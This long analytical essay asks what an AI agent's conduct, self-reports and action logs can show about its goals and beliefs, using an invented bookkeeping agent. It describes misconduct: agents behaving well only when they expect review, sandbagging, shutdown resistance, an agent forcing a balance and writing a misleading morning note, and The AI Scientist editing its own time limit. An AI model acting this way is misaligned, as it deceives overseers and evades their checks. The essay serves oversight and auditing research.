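The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call a version of this the gaming problem. Animal researchers look for markers of sentience, such as an animal tending its wounds. According to Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, an AI system may show such markers because it is sentient or because it has learned to persuade people that it is. In *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals*, Birch and Andrews (2024) hold that studying animals could help with AI only if researchers first deal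 with this problem. Even a system without sentience could have objectives that "could be well served by persuading users of its sentience", according to an excerpt from their earlier essay published by LSE (2023). An obvious example would be a companion app that its developer rewards for long conversations.

Eric Schwitzgebel compares this to mimicry in nature. Birds avoid the monarch butterfly because it tastes bad, and the viceroy evolved similar colouring because birds mistake it for a monarch. Once biologists knew this, they could no longer infer from the colouring that viceroys taste bad, but they had no evidence that viceroys taste good either, and experiments in the early 1990s found that birds dislike them too. Learning that a resemblance came about through imitation removes a reason to believe in the underlying trait, but it isn't evidence that the trait is absent.

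*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) expresses the point in terms of likelihoods. Training on human text makes a system more likely to produce humanlike reports even if nothing humanlike lies behind them, so the reports are weaker evidence that something does. The same reasoning applies to a bookkeeper's morning note that includes the sentence "The 412 euros bothered me, so I checked them twice." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human would write this with probability 0.3 after checking twice and 0.03 otherwise, because most people don't invent such details. A manager who began at 50% would then be about 91% confident that the bookkeeper had checked twice. For an agent trained on thousands of conscientious notes, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.2, and the same sentence would raise the manager's confidence only to 60%.

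Imitation explains some kinds of conduct much better than others. A model can pick up the tone of a careful bookkeeper from text without being careful. To reconcile a ledger that nobody has seen before, though, it needs a process that matches the entries correctly, because no text contains the answer. Correct work on new problems is therefore fairly good evidence of reasoning, in the sense of a process that takes the relevant facts into account. Expressions of worry, honesty or diligence are weak evidence of goals and even weaker evidence of feelings.

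A system's talk of consciousness is much weaker evidence that it is conscious if the system was trained on such talk. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers suggested that researchers could reduce this problem by training a model on text without any such talk and seeing whether it described consciousness anyway. If it did, that would be at least somewhat stronger evidence. The same test would be harder to run for goals, because almost any text about people at work is partly about what they were trying to achieve.

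### Is the evidence accepted selectively?

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that people apply the point about training only when it suits them. When an AI system gives the date of the Battle of Hastings, they believe it, and they argue with its analysis and accept its corrections. When the same system reports finding a problem interesting, they put the report down to patterns in its training data, although it learned history from human text too. People also tend to believe a system's denial of feelings and explain away its claims to have them, even though training shapes both. They count behaviour as evidence until it begins to suggest that the system has inner states, then object that it is only silicon and software. Petruzella concludes that people who reason like this couldn't find out if AI systems had feelings, without claiming that the systems do.

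The obvious reply, which Petruzella discusses, is that text about 1066 comes from historians who examined the evidence, so a model trained on it has an indirect connection to the facts. Text about feelings comes from human feelings and does not connect the model to its own states. Petruzella answers that people's reports of their feelings have no external chain of evidence behind them either, and that people trust AI on factual matters mainly because they can check what it says. If so, anyone who dismisses an AI system's reports about itself should say how those reports could be checked, such as by testing whether they stay consistent over time or match measurements from inside the network.

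The reply about historians seems right as far as it goes, since the same training can make a model more reliable about one subject but not another. But Petruzella is also right about denials. A manager who discounts "I was careful" because the agent would say that anyway should discount "I have no goals of my own" for the same reason. Claims about the work are easier to check than either. If the agent reports that it opened the bank statement before posting the entry, the manager can look in the log.

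### Block's lookup table

On all these arguments, very good behaviour is at least evidence of reasoning. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by Ned Block, is the best-known challenge to that claim. Block argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it, which is roughly what Alan Turing's test measures.

Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation two parties could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the character consistent, they might use the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores these conversations. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.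 The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block uses a chess example to answer the objection that he has changed what "intelligent" means. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black on one board and White on the other, and appears to be a genius, but is copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Anyone who learns this stops thinking that Jones's games show talent, which suggests that the ordinary idea of intelligence already includes how a performance came about. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows it to be unintelligent.

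Such a machine would need an absurd amount of memory. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, which means an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go in 10<sup>1500</sup> ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is.

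Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asked how long a conversation such a machine could sustain if it had to obey the laws of physics. Speech at 200 words a minute carries about 16.7 bits of information a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times every second. If the machine can store *N* bits, its memory runs out after roughly

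$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7} \text{ seconds}$$

Shieber supposed a memory as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space vastly smaller than an atom. Such a memory holds *N* ≈ 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits, which limits the conversation to about 37 seconds. Making the universe ten times older adds only about 0.6 seconds, because the limit grows with the logarithm of *N*. Allowing for the time signals need to cross the memory reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. With a memory one mile in radius that holds a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is under 6 seconds.

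This does not refute Block's argument about the meaning of "intelligence", but a finance manager is dealing with a physically possible agent. If a ledger has 1,000 invoices and each could be for any amount up to 1,000 euros, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible sets of amounts, too many for any agent to have stored the answers. An agent that reliably reconciles new ledgers must be computing the answers with a compact method that works across ledgers, and the manager can conclude this from its conduct alone.

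The manager can't infer what the agent is computing. Block suggests that a hybrid of stored replies and simple tricks might do as well as most people in conversation. An agent could likewise handle familiar ledgers with shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar ones. Block also describes a machine that predicts what a person would type by working out the path of every particle in their body. This machine doesn't need a giant table, so Shieber's limit doesn't apply to it. Block thinks it isn't intelligent either, though many people would disagree in this case.

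### Beliefs as a way of predicting

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. People take the physical stance when they use the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. They take the design stance when they assume that an alarm clock will do what its maker intended. They take the intentional stance when they treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance really has beliefs, and that there is nothing more to having them. He therefore rejects the assumption that a belief is a hidden item which behaviour may or may not reveal.

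Dennett doesn't ascribe beliefs and desires to everything whose behaviour they would fit. A lectern stays where it is, as it would if it wanted to stay there, but he excludes it because saying so predicts nothing that people didn't already know. A thermostat only just qualifies. It might "believe" that the room is too cold, but the same device connected to a water tank would "believe" something about water. Dennett then imagines giving it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition requires more complicated inner workings and leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, until it makes sense to say its beliefs are about heat and this particular room. So although Dennett defines belief by prediction, rich enough behaviour also limits what can be going on inside.

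In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well this kind of prediction works. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, some about how likely the answer was and others that had it make a decision or accept a bet. They then used its answers to some of the questions to estimate its degree of belief as a single number, and used that number to predict its other answers.

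For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate for subject areas and ways of posing the decision that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the method. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Beliefs also shifted as a model reasoned through a case, so a belief measured in one run may not be one the model holds in general. The tests covered yes-or-no facts, not goals, and a degree of belief in this sense implies nothing about consciousness.

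The intentional stance mainly supports one of the three claims about the ledger, that future ledgers will be right. Suppose the agent puts a 60% probability on a payment being a bank charge. If its stated probabilities predict its decisions, the manager can anticipate which entries it will post and which it will query. The stance adds little support for the claim that this ledger is right, because the manager can check that directly against the documents.

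Dennett's view helps less with the claim that the agent used acceptable means. "It wants the books to be right" and "it wants the books to balance" predict the same conduct in every month when the books balance honestly. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes be equally good, with no further fact about which is correct. But these two would predict different conduct in a month when the books are off by an amount that no document explains, so Dennett could say that the manager hasn't seen enough of the pattern yet.

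### Apes, actors and AI scheming

To see more of how models behave, researchers often put them in situations where they would gain from misconduct. Since about 2024, many researchers running such experiments have reported that models "scheme", meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They work at AISI and take the risk of scheming seriously, but they think the field has been repeating mistakes from the ape research.

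Early research on teaching apes sign language seemed promising. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird", apparently inventing a phrase. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs Nim made. Trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, much as the owner of Clever Hans, a horse famous for seeming to do arithmetic, had unknowingly signalled when to stop tapping its hoof. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, which repeated requests for an orange in no particular order. Nim had apparently learned that signing a lot brought food. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

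Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, having no clear theory of what counts as scheming, and describing results in language that assumes intent. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker, but a researcher had suggested using the site and did the browsing. In an experiment on deliberate underperformance, researchers had told the models to underperform, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. Some models appear to resist being shut down after receiving conflicting orders. As a harmless comparison, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert, mentioning that another is better, and seeing whether it wavers in the same way. They also compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor, whose betrayal of friends on stage doesn't show what the actor wants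 or would do elsewhere.

They anticipate several objections. They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because chimpanzees weren't becoming more capable every few months, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish early. But they don't accept that the danger justifies a lower standard of evidence. That seems right, and it still leaves room for caution. A manager who puts the chance of a forced balance at 3% may sensibly pay for a second person to approve entries if a false one would be very costly, without believing that the chance is any higher.

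The actor comparison is less reassuring for people who delegate real work. If an agent plays a crooked bookkeeper while connected to a company's ledger, its entries are real, and the company loses the money whether or not the agent meant it. The comparison still gives good reason to doubt that conduct in a contrived scenario predicts conduct at work. AISI's later study of cheating avoids part of this problem because nobody prompted the models to cheat and the study counted cases regardless of intent.

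Intent still matters for deciding what to do about misconduct. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) borrows a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and can't do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against someone else. Smith and colleagues argue that a single deceptive act rarely shows which of these descriptions fits a model, and that role-play makes it even harder to tell. They suggest watching whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting from habit.

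The manager's software supplier could do something similar by giving the agent ledgers with an unexplained discrepancy and varying what the agent is told about who will review them. If the agent posts the discrepancy to an obscure account every time, it has a bad habit that ordinary tests will reveal and further training may remove. If it does so only when it expects no review, it is responding to what other people will see, and it may behave perfectly whenever it thinks it is being tested.

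## Why the same actions can fit different beliefs and goals

Suppose the supplier has not run that experiment and has only a record of the agent's ordinary work, which consists of 300 correct ledgers with a document behind every entry. That record fits both of the goals compared earlier, correct books and books that merely balance. This is an example of *underdetermination*, in which the same evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations. Researchers have proved how far underdetermination extends when we infer an agent's goals or beliefs from its actions, and which extra assumptions would reduce it.

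### Many goals fit one pattern of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Computer scientists represent the goals with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and the behaviour with a *policy*, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there can be a great many. One of them scores every action zero, which makes all policies equally good and therefore all optimal.

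The ledger provides a small example. The scores below are invented.

| What the agent cares about | Trace a difference to its document | Force the balance although a document exists | Report a difference that no document explains | Force the balance when no document exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct books | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Balanced books, with a slight dislike of odd entries | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
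| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As long as a document exists, tracing the difference scores at least as well as forcing the balance in every row. An optimal agent with any of these goals could therefore have produced the record.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. Here that would be the one that rewards correct books, because under it tracing the difference scores 2 points higher than the alternatives, compared with 0.1 under the other. But an agent that preferred tracing by only 0.1 would have left the same record, so the rule picks a reward function without showing that it is the agent's actual one.

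### Telling goals from mistakes

One month without a document would distinguish the first two rows of the table if the agent always did what was best given its beliefs and goals. But real agents make mistakes. If the agent posts the 412 euros to an obscure account that month, it may have wanted balanced books, or it may have wanted correct books and mistaken the difference for a bank charge.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for people, though their mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner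 turns one into the other, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce that behaviour. An observer who assumes nothing about how rational the agent is therefore can't use its behaviour to rule out any goal.

They illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house that Bob can beat only if he holds the other two tens, and he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated from the odds that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to gain Bob's affection by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has them. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same call.

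Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching a human Alice play more hands, especially hands in which she knows Bob's cards, would settle the matter in practice, but only because people already assume a great deal about how other people think. Their proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing. This makes the problem worse than the one Ng and Russell described, which observers can largely overcome by watching an optimal agent in enough environments.

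### Why simpler explanations do not settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any description that fits must contain enough information to generate the agent's behaviour, and they found three that contain hardly anything else:

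- The agent wants nothing and simply follows its policy.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and always succeeds.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always fails.

In a talk about the result, Armstrong similarly said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour are that people are fully rational, fully anti-rational, or have no preferences at all. None of these explanations fits what people usually mean by understanding a person's goals.

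Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible description is longer because it has to separate biases from preferences. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Almost everyone would call this a bias, whereas paying more for chocolate that tastes better is a preference. But a description that correctly separates the two needs information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

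This part of their argument is a conjecture. The sensible description could turn out to be the shortest way of generating the behaviour, in which case a preference for simplicity would select it over the three above. But reversing both the goals and the planner would still give a description almost as short, because the reversal adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. If the sensible description is that the agent wants correct books and is good at producing them, the reversed one is that it wants incorrect books and is so bad at planning that it nearly always produces correct ones.

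Both descriptions predict the same entries from the current agent, so a manager who will never change it can ignore the difference. The predictions differ if a developer improves the agent's planning without changing its goals. An agent whose goal is correct books would then make fewer errors, while one whose goal is incorrect books would start producing them.

Hardly anyone would take the reversed description seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't recommend it. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. For the bookkeeping agent, a reasonable assumption is that a system that handles hard accounting problems well is at least somewhat competent at getting what it wants. This assumption rules out the reversed description, but it doesn't help decide between "wants correct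 books" and "wants balanced books", since both describe a competent agent.

### World models and grounding

An agent's beliefs can remain unclear even if an observer knows its goal and the agent pursues that goal without error. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much such an observer could predict about the agent's decisions in a setting where nobody has seen it act (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*).

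Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts on a *world model*, which is a set of assumptions about what causes what. In this model, a rule determines each variable, such as a patient's blood pressure, from other variables and unobserved factors. To predict the effect of changing the blood pressure, the agent replaces that variable's rule with a fixed value and recalculates the rest. A belief is any probability that follows from the model. They claim only that the agent behaves as if it had such a model, not that one literally exists inside a network. This is a version of the intentional stance.

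An agent is *grounded* in a setting if, for every decision it could make there, its world model gives the correct probabilities of everything observers record. A grounded medical agent correctly predicts how often each treatment works in the hospital where it trained, but it may be wrong about why.

### Two agents that nobody can tell apart

In their example, an agent chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and its goal is to help as many patients as possible. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type. Bellot and colleagues wrote down two different world models, and both give these results for ordinary patients:

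| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |
| **Share of patients helped** | | **0.4** | **0.6** |

The two models match on every row, so they match on everything an observer could record in this hospital, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. An agent with either model would be grounded and would choose B. More data from the same hospital couldn't show which model the agent has.

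Now suppose that the hospital wants to use the agent for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The two models give different results:

| Type of patient | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
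| **Share of patients helped** | **0.2** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.4** |

An agent with model 1 expects A to help 20% of patients and B to help 80%, so it still chooses B. An agent with model 2 expects A to help 80% and B to help 40%, so it switches to A.

The models still make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because those patients' blood pressure was at level 1 anyway. Their predictions differ for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure had always been at level 0. Nobody has seen how these patients respond to either treatment at level 1, so the agent has to rely on its world model's predictions, and its past decisions don't show what those are.

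The ledger record could have a similar gap. If every ledger with a large unexplained difference has gone to a human reviewer, the record has no examples of such ledgers going unreviewed. Two agents with identical records could have different beliefs about what would happen if they posted the difference and nobody reviewed it.

### What observers can still predict

The record does limit what the agent can believe. In the example, 40% of patients already have blood pressure at level 1. B works for all of them, and A works for half, or 20% of all patients. The agent could expect anything for the remaining 60%, so it must expect B to help between 40% and 100% of patients on the drug, and A to help between 20% and 80%.

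Let *Z* be the level of blood pressure, and let *Y* equal 1 if the treatment works. The smallest advantage that the agent could expect B to have over A is B's lowest possible value minus A's highest:

$$P_B(Z=1,\,Y=1) - \big[P_A(Z=1,\,Y=1) + P_A(Z=0)\big] = 0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$$

A negative result means the agent might prefer A. The same calculation for A's advantage over B gives −0.8, so the agent might also prefer B, and an observer can't rule out either treatment.

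With a different record, an observer could rule out A. Suppose that 90% of all patients had blood pressure at level 1 before the drug. Suppose also that 80% of all patients were at level 1 and responded to B, while 20% were at level 1 and responded to A. The agent would then have to expect B to help at least 80% of patients on the drug and A to help at most 30%, so it would not choose A. In general, a record supports firmer predictions about a new condition if that condition was already common in the record. Bellot and colleagues also proved that these limits are exact for a change of this kind. If the limits don't rule out a decision, there are two world models that fit every observation but disagree about that decision, so no further analysis of the same record could settle it.

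The calculation requires the observer to know exactly what has changed. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure works differently at a new hospital, it might prefer either treatment by any margin, and its past decisions can't rule out any of these possibilities. Some information about the new hospital helps. Suppose the agent and the observer both know that the share of patients at level 1 has risen from 40% to 90%. The smallest possible advantage of B over A is then −0.55, which is higher than the −1 that would apply with no information but still too low to rule out A.

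Bellot and colleagues also asked whether observers could tell from an agent's behaviour if it considers its own decisions fair or harmful. By their definition, an agent considers a decision fair if it believes the decision would have turned out equally well for the same person had they belonged to another group, such as another sex. Behaviour can't settle this, because any record of it fits both a belief in perfect fairness and a belief in considerable unfairness. Behaviour does constrain another measure, direct discrimination, which compares the results the agent expects for two groups when everything else about the case stays the same.

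By their definition, a decision is harmful if the person would have been better off under some default decision. Observers can calculate lower and upper limits on how much of this harm the agent believes it is doing. A hospital could therefore learn roughly how much harm an agent expects a treatment to cause, but not whether the agent believes it treats men and women alike in the sense above.

### Why several environments help

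Seeing the agent in more than one environment narrows down which world models it could have, because a model has to fit all of them. Suppose a clinic plans to fix both its patients' blood pressure and their diet. In an ordinary hospital, perhaps 20% of patients happen to have the right blood pressure and diet, which leaves 80% for whom the agent could expect anything. In a hospital that puts everyone on the diet, the share with both might be 40%, which leaves only 60%. We can then rule out world models that fit the first hospital but give wrong results for the second.

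Bellot and colleagues proved that the limits from several environments of this kind are at least as narrow as those from one. But the additional environments have to differ in a relevant way to narrow the limits further. Another 300 ledgers that all went to a reviewer wouldn't show what the agent expects to happen without a reviewer, so the supplier has a reason to run the experiment instead of only collecting records.

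### How much depends on the assumptions

Most of these results assume that the agent's beliefs match the observed probabilities exactly, that it always chooses what it expects to be best, and that observers know its goal and have unlimited data. Real agents won't meet these conditions, and Bellot and colleagues calculated what happens when some hold only approximately. If the agent's probabilities can differ from the observed ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the limits in the medical example widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent notices only large differences between treatments, an observer can rule out a treatment only when its disadvantage is large enough.

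The assumption that observers know the goal is the hardest to accept. The medical agent might pursue its own idea of health instead of the one its developers measure. Suppose that when the developers' measure counts a patient as healthy, the agent's idea agrees at least 90% of the time. The limits are then −0.64 and −0.82, so the record still gives some information about what the agent will do. If we assume nothing about how the two ideas are related, both limits are −1 and the record gives no information. That is close to the situation Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A company that runs a language model as a bookkeeper is closer to that situation than to the original medical example, because it knows what it told the agent to do but not what training led the agent to pursue.

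In another respect, the limits are too pessimistic. They cover every world model that fits the record, however strange, without weighting them by probability. An observer who knows something about the agent's causal beliefs can rule out many of these models. In the medical example, a patient's hidden type affects both blood pressure and the outcome. If the observer knew that the agent believed in no such hidden factor, they could infer that it expected other patients, once at blood pressure level 1, to respond like those who were already there. B worked for all of those patients and A for half, so the observer could predict that the agent would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption of this kind narrows the limits.

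People make such assumptions all the time, usually with good reason. A manager who considers some world models much more likely than others can predict the agent with more confidence than the limits allow. But that extra confidence comes from the manager's view of what the agent is probably like, and someone with a different view could expect something else from the same record.

### Is prediction in familiar settings enough?

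The manager might reply that none of this matters for ordinary bookkeeping. Next month's ledger will be much like the last one, and both medical agents choose B for ordinary patients. If two agents behave identically in every situation the manager will ever face, the manager doesn't need to know which one is keeping the books.

This is a good reply for routine work, and the theory supports it. A grounded agent with a known goal is predictable in the setting where observers have already seen it act. People rely on colleagues in much the same way, without knowing what those colleagues would do in an unlikely emergency.

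An unfamiliar setting can be hard to recognise. The chart of a patient on the blood pressure drug shows level 1, like the charts of thousands of earlier patients. B worked for all those patients, so a doctor who went by the chart would confidently expect the agent to choose B. But an agent with model 2 that knows about the drug would choose A, because the reading has a different cause this time and the agent's decision depends on the cause.

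Something similar can happen when a company starts to trust an agent. The company might review the agent's first 300 ledgers and then cancel the reviews because all 300 were correct. The 301st ledger may contain the same kinds of invoices, but the record doesn't cover how the agent works without review. The manager can reasonably rely on the record while the reviews continue, but cancelling them requires some further reason to think the agent will keep working the same way.

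### Asking the model what it would do

One way to fill the gap is to describe the new situation to the model and ask how it would act. Bellot and colleagues exclude this kind of evidence, noting that what a system says it will do may not match what it does. But many safety tests rely on it. They give a language model a short description of a situation and ask it to choose or judge an action. In one example, the model is a babysitter who can either keep a child safe or expose the child to something potentially lethal.

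Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a language model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how the same model behaves as an agent. They compare the tests with personality questionnaires, which psychologists trust only if the answers correlate with behaviour. For example, someone who scores as extraverted should also act that way at parties. The answers a language model gives on its own would have to predict its behaviour across the variety of real situations, and also when it runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that feeds it information and carries out its commands.

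Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that the answers carry over to the scaffold, because the model's circumstances there are so different. In their main example of a question, the model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must decide whether to do so. An agent in that position would instead receive a stream of office material, including messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email announcing a new model. It would have to recognize the moral choice and work out the relevant facts for itself. It could also do almost anything that a remote worker can do with a keyboard and mouse, whereas the questionnaire offers only two answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also expect the model's interactions with its surroundings and its internal processing to differ, so the causes of its answers may not be the causes of the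 agent's actions.

The questionnaire also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report it accurately. METR's finding that models disavowed the shortcuts they took is a reason to doubt that they can be relied on for this, though it doesn't show how often answers and actions differ. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that it is still an open empirical question whether the answers carry over to actions.

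In a questionnaire, an evaluator might tell a model that the ledger is off by 412 euros with no document to explain it, and ask whether the model would report the difference or post it to sundry expenses. Almost any current model would presumably choose to report it, since that is the advice in accounting textbooks. On the job, the 412 euros might turn up after several hundred tool calls, among rounding errors and a bank statement that failed to load, with an instruction to finish by morning. An agent that would force the books to balance in that situation could easily have given the right answer to the questionnaire, so that answer is weak evidence, much like the morning note.

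## What an audit of an agent's actions can and cannot establish

If the log shows what the agent did with an unexplained 412 euros, the manager doesn't need the agent's prediction of what it would do. But a clean log alone is only weak evidence, because an unsupported entry can look like a supported one. An audit also compares the log with the bank's and accounting software's records, the agent's permissions and its morning note.

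Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, followed this kind of work in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The laboratory's researchers examine outputs, logs and failures afterwards rather than watching the agents continuously. Some results that looked complete turned out to come from a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

### Going through the log

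Suppose the auditor finds four entries in the log that bear on the 412 euros:

| Time | Tool call | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Open the bank statement | 214 lines |
| 02:31 | Search the invoices for 412.00 | No results |
| 02:36 | Post 412.00 to sundry expenses, with the memo "bank charge" and no document | Accepted |
| 02:52 | Send the morning note | Sent |

The auditor needs to know who wrote these entries. If the agent wrote them, they are a self-report. If the software that carries the agent's commands to the accounting system wrote them, they don't depend on the agent's honesty. The auditor can also compare the log with the records that the accounting system and the bank keep of what they received.

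In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe a way to automate part of this comparison. They work at Oracle, where an agent diagnoses database faults and fills in a record of each step. Separate programs record its tool calls, the commands it runs and the files it changes. After each session, a script compares the two sets of records. It finds calls that the agent left out of its record, as well as steps that the agent may have invented because they don't appear in the independent logs. The script also checks whether the details match. In one type of error, the agent reported searching the Montreal region when its command named Ashburn.

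An agent that can edit the log could delete the 02:36 entry. Vispute and Kadam therefore keep the independent logs in a folder that the agent can read but not change. Another common protection is to give each entry a checksum computed from the previous entry, so that if an entry is later changed, the checksums no longer match. Neither measure helps if an entry was false when the software wrote it.

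A protected log can still have gaps. One way to check is to compare its count with the ledger's. If the ledger grew from 1,204 entries in the evening to 1,391 in the morning, the log should contain 187 postings, so a log with only 186 is missing one.

Small gaps in monitoring add up over a long task. Under the assumptions in *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a monitor that covers 99% of the ways an agent can act has about a 63% chance of missing at least one of 100 independent actions, and a 95% chance of missing at least one of 300. The missed action may be trivial, though, and the chance of missing one particular action, such as the 412-euro posting, is still 1%. Gaps are also rarely random. A log that covers the accounting system but not email will contain every posting and none of the messages, so the auditor needs to know which of the agent's tools the log covers.

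Next, the auditor compares the entries with the agent's permissions. Vispute and Kadam's record starts with those permissions and the people and systems that delegated the job. In their example, the agent has permission only to read monitoring data for the payments team. Software permissions can be broader than the company's rules. The accounting system accepted the 02:36 posting, so the agent had the access it needed, but the company may still require a document or a person's approval for every entry.

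Last, the manager can compare the log with the morning note, which states that nothing remains open even though the log contains a posting with no supporting document. The manager can establish that the note is misleading without knowing why the agent made the posting.

### What a complete record establishes

If the record is complete and nobody could have altered it, it settles several questions about the night's work:

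- What the agent did: it posted 412 euros to sundry expenses and cited no document.
- The order in which it acted: it made the posting five minutes after its search of the invoices found nothing.
- The access it had: it could post to that account without anyone's approval.
- The information it had received by then: all 214 lines of the bank statement.
- Whether its account of its actions is true: if it reports that it also searched the supplier's emails, and the log contains no such search, the report is false.

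The order of events can also rule out some of the agent's stated reasons. Suppose the agent says it made the posting because the bank statement showed a charge. If it opened the statement only after making the posting, and had no other access to the statement's contents, the explanation is false.

A complete log matters most for claims that something didn't happen. One entry is enough to show that an agent opened a bank statement, but to show that it never contacted the bank, the auditor needs a log that covers every way it could have done so.

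An action record can also show a broken rule that isn't visible in the finished work. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reader of the final results could easily have missed this, but an auditor with a record of the edits could see it without knowing the system's motives.

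### What the record leaves open

The log shows that the agent received the bank statement, but the agent may not have used it. One of the statement's 214 lines might identify the 412 euros as a refund to a customer. The agent could have taken that line into account, misread it or ignored it, and the log would be the same. Finding out which it did takes an experiment, such as re-running the agent with the line removed.

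The log also contains only the options the agent pursued. An agent that considered reporting the difference and decided against it leaves the same log as one that never thought of it. A manager would probably be more worried about the first agent and want to correct the second agent's instructions.

An agent's actions also do not show why it chose them. Vispute and Kadam compare two runs in which their agent makes identical tool calls to check the same part of a failing database. In one run, it is working through the system layer by layer, and in the other, it has noticed a clue in an error message. Even an observer who can read everything the model wrote may not learn the reason, because the model may not have stated it or may have made one up afterwards.

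The record also can't establish what the agent would do in other conditions, as with the two medical agents whose past decisions were identical. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) discuss a similar case from robotics in *Position*. A controller that moved a robot in a fixed rhythm did about as well on standard tests as controllers that had learned to use the robot's sensors. When the sensor readings became noisy, the learned controllers did much worse, while the fixed-rhythm one kept working because it didn't use the sensors.

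### Three explanations of one entry

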